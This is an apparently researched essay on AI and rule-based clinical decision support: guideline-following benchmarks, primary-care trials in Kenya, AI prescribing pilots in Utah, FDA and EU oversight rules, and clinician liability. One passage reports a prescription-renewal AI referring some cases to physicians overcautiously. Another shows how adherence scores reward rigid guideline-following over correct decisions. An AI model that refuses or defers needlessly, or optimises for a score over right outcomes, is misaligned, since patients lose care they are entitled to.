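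On MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions about cancer treatment, the same LLM scored 68.8% alone and 69.7% with MedDEx. Lu and colleagues explain that several answers may still be open when the software reaches the end of the tree, and the LLM then has to pick one. The software can't help with that choice when the guideline leaves it to the doctor.

In a test on lung cancer, none of the prompts tried made a small LLM as accurate as software given the same facts. The task was to decide which treatment scenario a patient belonged to, and the software agreed exactly with the reference in 79.9% of cases. The LLM did so in 38.3% of cases when it had only a list of scenarios, and in 59.5% when it also had the guideline's entry rules word for word. Telling it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%. When the LLM reasoned step by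 step, it found the right broad group of scenarios as often as the software did (94.2%), so most of its mistakes were between scenarios within a group, where a single fact can determine the right one.

The software depends on the facts it receives. When the researchers replaced the fixed list with a free-text summary and let the LLM estimate the stage, the rate at which the software's scenario exactly matched the one in clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. Even the complete system got the exact stage right in at most 32% of lung cancer cases, but it still often reached a suitable plan because neighbouring stages can lead to the same treatment.

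These LLMs had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are far weaker than the best available. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the software's rules, but did not test how well either model follows a guideline. A model that rarely makes mistakes in following a guideline would gain much less from the software than Qwen3-8B did.

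Stronger models still make mistakes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that 42% of a set of questions based on cancer guidelines were too hard for all nine leading models tested. The models did especially badly when they had to decide which pathway applied before reasoning within it. In 3% to 9% of questions, a model's reasoning contained the correct next step but its final decision did not, an error that fixed software prevents. Models also struggle with long, fragmented medical records. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over such records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9% of tasks.

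The strongest models might still benefit from fixed rules, but measuring how much would require comparing the same strong model with and without them. Even if accuracy were equal, advice from rules would be easier to trace.

### Noticing that the usual answer is wrong

Every case in MEGA-CDP comes with a guideline that fits. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite situation in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, that each suggest a familiar answer but contain a reason to reject it. In one, a patient who takes an anticoagulant is drowsy. The familiar response is a head scan to look for bleeding, but the patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The right answer is to gather more information. Other questions give a laboratory value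 at or just past a well-known cut-off and describe circumstances in which that cut-off doesn't apply.

Of the models available by December 2024, the best four were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%) and OpenAI's o1 (48%). Five physicians averaged 66%. When a question described an amputation that made an ordinary blood pressure reading impossible, o1 suggested measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist.

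Newer models have closed this gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, repeated the test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did about as well as the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five. The 2025 result therefore no longer describes good models. The comparison is rough, though, because the physicians' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%, and some of the newer models may have been trained on the questions, which were already public.

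Models from the same period did less well on *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases. In one case of each pair, an LLM has replaced the decisive findings so that the correct diagnosis changes. The test measures how often a model diagnoses the original correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered case. GPT-5 did this in 52% of the pairs whose original it had diagnosed correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings completely.

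The test is deliberately hard. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the two diagnoses were initially almost equally likely, and left the rest of each description unchanged, so much of it still fitted the original diagnosis. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them. However, the study compares the models only with other models, and doctors might also make many of the same mistakes.

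The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of exceptions. A missing brain is like Meehl's broken leg, obvious to anyone who stops to think about it. In MedEinst, the decisive finding is one ordinary symptom among many. Good models of 2025 seem to have caught obvious exceptions about as often as physicians did, but to have missed many subtle ones. Newer models may miss fewer.

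### A drug for another drug's side effect

Quiet exceptions also matter in real treatment. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, low potassium and swollen feet. She was unsteady and often missed her tablets, and a recent scan had shown that her heart was pumping more weakly. Her drugs included diltiazem, which slows the heart, and furosemide, a diuretic that rids the body of fluid.

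Her swelling was a side effect of diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and furosemide lowers potassium, so it made her deficiency worse. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which they mistake a side effect for a new illness and treat it with another drug. Her physician replaced the diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched a third drug to a once-daily version. Her heart condition and swelling both improved.

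Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines and other authoritative documents. It recommended a higher dose of furosemide and two additional drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians and hospitals also failed to identify the cascade, although they did mention the missed tablets.

Taking more diuretic is sensible advice for most patients with heart failure and swollen feet, but it was wrong for this woman because of the order in which her drugs and symptoms had appeared. Guidelines seldom consider that order. Kaul and Khurshid are critics of guideline-based AI and had reason to choose a case that went badly, so their example shows that this failure happens but not how often.

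A second example suggests that an LLM's rigidity can come from the sources it has to rely on. A 28-year-old woman had repeated attacks of pancreatitis, and her doctors found a variant in the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. They gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that is not approved for pancreatitis, and the attacks stopped. Google's Gemini, asked to check possible answers against the drug's official label, accepted "ineffective" as correct. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the published case report, which contained evidence missing from the label, Gemini could weigh that evidence. It accepted that the drug could work, but still rejected it for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol.

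### What an adherence score rewards

The check that Gemini failed is a copy of one that developers used to build a set of test questions about drugs. Pharmacists also reviewed those questions and may have caught such errors. Without their review, a model would have been marked wrong for recommending the treatment that worked.

Tests of adherence to guidelines have a similar weakness. The largest is CPGBench, which Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had an LLM write a conversation for each one, set in a situation where the recommendation properly applies. The model under test continues the conversation, and another LLM judges whether it followed the recommendation. GPT-5 followed it in 63.2% of cases and Llama 3 8B, the weakest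 of the eight models, in 21.8%. Most models identified the recommendation far more often than they applied it.

These scores are useful for finding models that don't apply what they have learned. But the test includes no patient for whom the recommendation is wrong, so a model that followed every guideline regardless of the patient would score 100%.

Adding patients who are exceptions would not help if the test still scored adherence. Suppose a guideline suits 950 of 1,000 patients:

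| | Follows the guideline | Adherence | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | for all 1,000 patients | 100% | 950 |
| Model B | for 940 of the 950 it suits and 10 of the 50 it doesn't | 95% | 980 |

Model B makes 30 more good decisions than Model A but has a lower adherence score. A developer who trained models to raise adherence would end up with Model A.

Guidelines also disagree, for example on blood pressure targets in kidney disease, so a model's score can depend on which guideline the question came from. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, point out that even when two guidelines agree on the answer, they may reach it by different steps, and a test that accepts only one sequence penalises the other. Their training method compares a model's reasoning with several acceptable sequences and credits the reasoning only if the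 final answer is right. This is fairer to different ways of following a guideline, but the right answers still mostly come from guidelines.

Tests could also reward a model for asking questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* describes cancer questions where the right response was to stop and get more information in 1,337 of 1,586 cases, so a model that always recommended a treatment would rightly do badly.

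Evidence from practice shows that an LLM's guidance can follow guidelines and still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where an LLM advised clinicians through the electronic record in 2024. The reviewing physicians found that its guidance matched local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%) but included actively harmful recommendations in 115. Since the guidance failed to match in only 14 records, at least 101 of the 115 had guidance that matched the guidelines and was also harmful in some respect. In 67 records, the harmful recommendation ended up in the clinician's final notes.

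### Plans that state their own conditions

An LLM can avoid committing to one branch of a guideline by writing a plan that covers several. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE). MCE lists the reasonable treatments, what has to be true for each, which tests would decide between them, and what to do after each result.

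One of MCE's plans concerned a 68-year-old whose lung cancer seemed to have come back after surgery. The patient also had scarred lungs, needed constant oxygen and could do little without help. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently damage what remained of the lungs. MCE ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, subject to further checks, including a biopsy, new scans and an assessment of what the lungs could tolerate. The doctors would go ahead if the results supported the treatment, switch to gentler palliative care if they counted against it, and keep to the cautious option and reassess if the answer stayed unclear.

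Such a plan is still a set of if-then rules, but it covers one patient, and a doctor can read and correct every condition. This approach suits patients for whom guidelines work poorly. In 74 of the 100 cases that Wang and colleagues selected, the guideline's recommendation was unclear, and in 63, several interacting factors kept doctors from using the standard treatment directly.

In a test of whether MCE helps physicians, 20 senior physicians wrote the requirements of a good plan for each of 40 cases. Then 250 other physicians each wrote plans for nine cases, three without help, three with a reference search tool and three with MCE. On a scale of 0 to 100 for meeting the requirements, the plans averaged 53 without help, 61 with the search tool and 66 with MCE. The biggest gains were in naming alternative treatments and the conditions for each. The plans MCE wrote on its own scored 19 points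 higher than the plans physicians wrote with it.

The score measures what is written in a plan, and MCE is designed to state conditions explicitly, while a physician may know that a frail patient needs a lung function test before radiotherapy and not write it down. The score does track quality to some extent, since it correlated fairly well (0.67) with physicians' opinions of whether whole plans were acceptable. But no patients received these treatments, and several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a Beijing technology company, so the results need independent confirmation.

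### An LLM in routine care

Tests on written cases can't show whether patients do better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this question in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officer could ignore the signal.

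Treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care, occurred within two weeks in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 585 patients without the assistant and 90 with it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

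The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a much smaller reduction, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Admissions and deaths were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the assistant and 17 without, and detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients.

The assistant did improve officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans. In a blinded comparison of 2,000 visits, it raised the odds of a higher rating from reviewers by about 70% for each. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool at Penda, estimated that it would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year there. Better plans may have had little effect on treatment failures because many illnesses in primary care clear up anyway. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not measurably change either.

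Officers often did not follow good advice. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since the advice was neutral or bad in only 82, at least 634 of these unjustified responses were to good advice. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, the problem was over-reliance on an LLM. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but more of the missed benefit in these clinics seems to lie in sound warnings that officers did not fully follow.

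## Dividing decisions between rules and clinicians

Clinicians who are free to override software do not always use their judgement where it helps. Clinical officers in Nairobi often ignored good warnings from their AI assistant, and physicians in Pakistan often accepted errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. A hospital or regulator can instead decide in advance which part of a decision belongs to the clinician, for example by making the clinician's opinion an input to the rule or by letting software act alone only on low-risk decisions.

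### A clinician's opinion as an item in the score

The Wells score estimates whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism. The doctor adds up points:

- 3 points for signs of a clot in a leg
- 3 points if the doctor thinks embolism is the likeliest diagnosis
- 1.5 points each for a pulse above 100, for recent surgery or immobility, and for an earlier clot
- 1 point each for coughing up blood and for cancer

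A Wells score above 4 means pulmonary embolism is "likely", and the patient should have a CT scan of the lungs. At 4 or below, embolism is "unlikely", and a normal result on a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of clots in the blood, is enough to rule it out without a scan.

A patient with a fast pulse two weeks after an operation scores 3, which is "unlikely". If the doctor also thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis, the total rises to 6, which is "likely". The doctor may have noticed something the score leaves out, such as breathlessness that came on within seconds. But the score limits the doctor's influence, because suspicion adds only 3 points, and a patient with no other points would still be rated "unlikely".

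The judgement item makes the Wells score less consistent, because two doctors can score the same patient differently, and a doctor who already wants a scan can get one by ticking the item. The revised Geneva score uses only facts such as age and pulse, and comparisons have generally found it about as accurate as the Wells score. Much of the doctor's suspicion may therefore come from signs that somebody could list, as with the gut feelings of the English clinicians about children with coughs.

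Hospital emergency teams use judgement differently. Many have a list of triggers for calling the team, such as a very fast pulse or very low blood pressure, and the last item is often that staff are worried. Worry is enough by itself to call the team, rather than adding to a total, and it can only increase the attention a patient gets. If the team had visited every patient to whom a Mayo Clinic nurse gave the highest worry score, about 16 of every 17 visits would have been to someone who did not then need intensive care. That may be acceptable when a visit takes only a few minutes. The trigger also depends on nurses using it, and Kim, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Nurses' Experience Following a Face-to-Face or Web-Based Intervention*, note that nurses may hesitate to seek help for a patient who is getting worse.

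### A grey zone with two cut-offs

A rule with a grey zone refers patients between two cut-offs to a clinician. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 predicts a disease, and a rule with a single cut-off at 50 classifies 1,000 patients:

| Score | Patients | Ill | Rule's verdict | Rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 600 | 3 | healthy | 3 |
| 20–39 | 150 | 12 | healthy | 12 |
| 40–49 | 50 | 18 | healthy | 18 |
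| 50–59 | 50 | 32 | ill | 18 |
| 60–79 | 70 | 60 | ill | 10 |
| 80–100 | 80 | 78 | ill | 2 |

The rule makes 63 errors, more than half of them among the 100 patients who score from 40 to 59. Suppose clinicians who examine these patients are right about 80% of them, and about 90% of the easier patients on either side. Two possible grey zones then compare like this:

| | Patients referred | Rule's errors | Clinicians' errors | All errors |
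|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grey zone | 0 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| 40 to 59 | 100 | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| 20 to 79 | 320 | 5 | 42 | 47 |

The narrow zone avoids 16 errors for 100 referrals. At ten minutes per referral, that is about an hour of a clinician's time per error avoided. The wide zone takes another 37 hours and avoids no more errors, because in the outer bands the rule is correct for about 90% of patients, as are the clinicians. Referral reduces errors only where the clinician is more accurate than the rule, which is the break-even condition for overrides applied to one band of scores.

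Where the zone belongs also depends on how much harm each error causes. If missing the disease is much worse than treating someone who doesn't have it, the zone should surround the treatment threshold, which may be far below 50.

Designers can use data from past cases to set the zone in which clinicians decide. CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, compares an existing AI's scores on past cases with the clinicians' opinions and the true outcomes. It learns at which scores the clinicians were right more often than the AI, and refers new cases with those scores to a clinician. On British mammograms it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers, and cut the reading work by two thirds. The researchers simulated this on past cases, so the result does not show how readers would behave if they knew that each case was difficult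 for the AI.

### Errors that never reach the clinician

Both versions of the grey zone still miss the three ill patients who scored below 20. Referral catches errors in cases that look uncertain, but an exception may not look uncertain, because the fact that would raise doubt is missing from the data or carries no weight. In the Swedish study of the ECG program, most of the 224 missed blockages had scores close to zero, so even a grey zone from 0.05 up to the cut-off of 0.50 could have caught at most 57 of them.

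Referral can also be too cautious. Doctronic, an American company, is piloting an AI in Utah that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. In the state's first review of the pilot, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of those referrals appropriate and the other 31%, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests, overcautious.

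When the AI did recommend renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of cases. This standard is generous, because two physicians who each agreed only 83% of the time would also meet it if their disagreements were independent. Physicians' disagreements tend to coincide, so the true figure for one physician is probably higher than 83%. The State of Utah has also reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. On these figures, the AI recommended about 22 renewals in every 1,000 requests that neither physician supported, and it had not marked any of them as doubtful.

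Catching errors that a system makes with high confidence requires a check that does not depend on that confidence. Clinicians can review a case when a nurse is worried or a patient asks to speak to a doctor, and they can also review a random sample of the cases the system classified as easy.

### Using overrides to correct the rule

Software usually prompts clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, but few hospitals do much with the answers. Hospitals could review the reasons alongside the patients' records, decide whether the rule or the clinician was right, and change the rule where it was wrong. In the Boston blood pressure trial, the most common reason was that the doctor would repeat the measurement, which suggests having the alert wait for a second reading.

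Reading every override would take too much staff time. The Alabama hospital had about 100,000 overrides of allergy alerts in 2023, and reading them at five minutes each would occupy four or five people full time. A random sample of 300 would estimate the share of justified overrides to within about six percentage points, and the reviewers could then concentrate on the alerts that perform worst.

The reviewers have to read the records, because the reasons clinicians give for overrides are unreliable and override counts can mislead. A program that treated frequent overrides as a sign of a bad rule could switch off kidney-related suggestions, which clinicians at the teaching hospital were nearly always wrong to dismiss. They also need a sample of patients who should have had an alert but did not, like the one Park and colleagues had in Oregon.

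### Authority that widens in stages

Software can also take over the action itself. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of authority. The examples here are added for illustration:

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | gives information | a graph of past blood pressure readings |
| A1 | gives advice | a red warning beside a treatment plan |
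| A2 | prepares an action, which a person must authorise | a drug order ready for the doctor to sign |
| A3 | acts within fixed limits, with no one authorising each case | a prescription that a doctor sees a week later |
| A4 | manages care over time and adapts | adjusting several drugs over months |

Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to each task in its setting, so one product can have several levels. They draw attention to the step from A1 to A2, where software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out once someone gives explicit and informed authorisation for each. They also highlight the step to A3, where actions no longer need that authorisation. They regard greater autonomy as optional and think hospitals should withhold or suspend an action when the conditions that made it safe no longer hold. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different people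 would classify the same system the same way.

A pilot in Utah crosses the A2–A3 boundary on a schedule. Since October 2026, Nolla Health has offered an app through which an AI can issue a first prescription for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The AI scores the severity of the acne and can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages:

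1. For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, over at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

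To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them is weak evidence of safety. If 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients it could still be 0.6%. The choice of task protects patients most, since creams for mild acne seldom do serious damage. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

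If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month during the last stage and five are clearly wrong, there is a 59% chance that the 10% sample contains none of them. A side effect would bring a case to a physician, but a patient whose skin disease was mistaken for acne may have no side effect, only a rash that does not improve. The weekly check-ins may catch this, because Nolla passes patients who do not improve to its clinicians.

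Doctronic's pilot has similar steps, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. It has met more resistance, and in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend it, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The state pointed out in its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still approving every renewal. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AI may prescribe but objects that the state is "giving something that is not human a medical license", and he wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Acne and repeat prescriptions are easy places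 to start, so success there would be weak evidence that AI can make harder decisions.

### What regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, set out its current position in January 2026 in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under American law, decision support software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

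1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as laboratory results, notes and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A drug allergy warning can meet all four criteria, but an AI that reads ECGs fails the first. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, so Nolla's app seems to be one. Utah's agreement leaves the company subject to federal law.

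The FDA connects the fourth condition to automation bias, including errors of omission. It reasons that the bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot, and a hospital's sepsis alert would probably not qualify either.

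Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's new guidance is looser than the 2022 version. The FDA used to regard software that gave a single answer as a device. It now chooses not to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also accepts a more general account of how the software works. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can harm patients.

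The fourth condition requires software to let clinicians check its advice, but doesn't require them to do so. CORA would have done well on this condition because it cited its sources, yet physicians still replaced some of their correct answers with its wrong ones.

The FDA has not settled how to treat LLMs. In August, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as grading a device by how independently it acts and how much an error would matter, which resembles the reasoning behind Utah's choice of acne. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), draft guidance should follow over the coming year.

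The European Union puts more weight on human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

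The Act may not cover the oldest systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the blood pressure alert in Boston would probably fall outside Article 14. A program that draws inferences from an expert's encoded knowledge, as MYCIN did, may fall within it. A rule applied literally can mislead a clinician just as an AI can, but the Act leaves that risk to other laws.

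### Who answers for the decision

Neither following a protocol nor departing from it settles whether a clinician was negligent. An English court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision and whether their view withstands logical analysis. American courts generally treat a guideline as evidence of good care, not as its definition. A doctor who gives a standard drug to a patient with a recorded reaction to it cannot rely on the protocol as a defence. Departing from the protocol is defensible if the doctor had a good reason and wrote it in the notes.

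Accepting and rejecting a system's advice may not carry equal legal risk. In a 2021 experiment by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose patient had come to harm. When an AI had recommended standard care, they judged the physician more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the physician. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow a recommendation of standard care even when the patient seems to be an exception.

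Using staff without clinical training does not remove an organisation's responsibility either. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held a hospital trust liable after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time and he left without seeing a nurse. The employer of a call adviser who reads from a script can face the same kind of claim.

When software acts alone, there may be no clinician to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Patients can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

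Some clinicians fall between these cases because they work with a system that somebody else chose. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts and found that people left accountability largely to institutions, while clinicians reported little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the finding raises doubts about laws that rely on the clinician as the safeguard.

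### A clinician who reviews everything may check nothing

All these arrangements depend on reviewers checking carefully. The doctor who reviewed Color Health's cancer lists had only seconds for each answer. If a hospital requires a signature on everything, reviewers may sign without checking and then be blamed for mistakes.

Rare errors are hard to find, even for people looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The volunteers weren't doctors, but a reviewer of a good AI faces much the same problem, which gets worse as the AI improves and its errors become rarer.

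The objection applies most strongly when a person reviews every case after seeing the AI's answer. It applies less to Nolla's first stage, in which two physicians judge each case independently, provided they decide before seeing the AI's prescription. Reviewing a small sample can also be better than reviewing every case, because a physician with 20 cases has time to read each record and think about the case.

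A hospital can test whether its reviewers are checking by adding invented patients with known errors to the review queue, and removing them before anyone acts on them. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and counts how many the screeners notice. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 errors, their signatures are good evidence that they checked the cases. If they catch only four, the hospital is in effect running the software without supervision, and should either limit it to decisions for which that is acceptable or give the reviewers fewer cases and more time.
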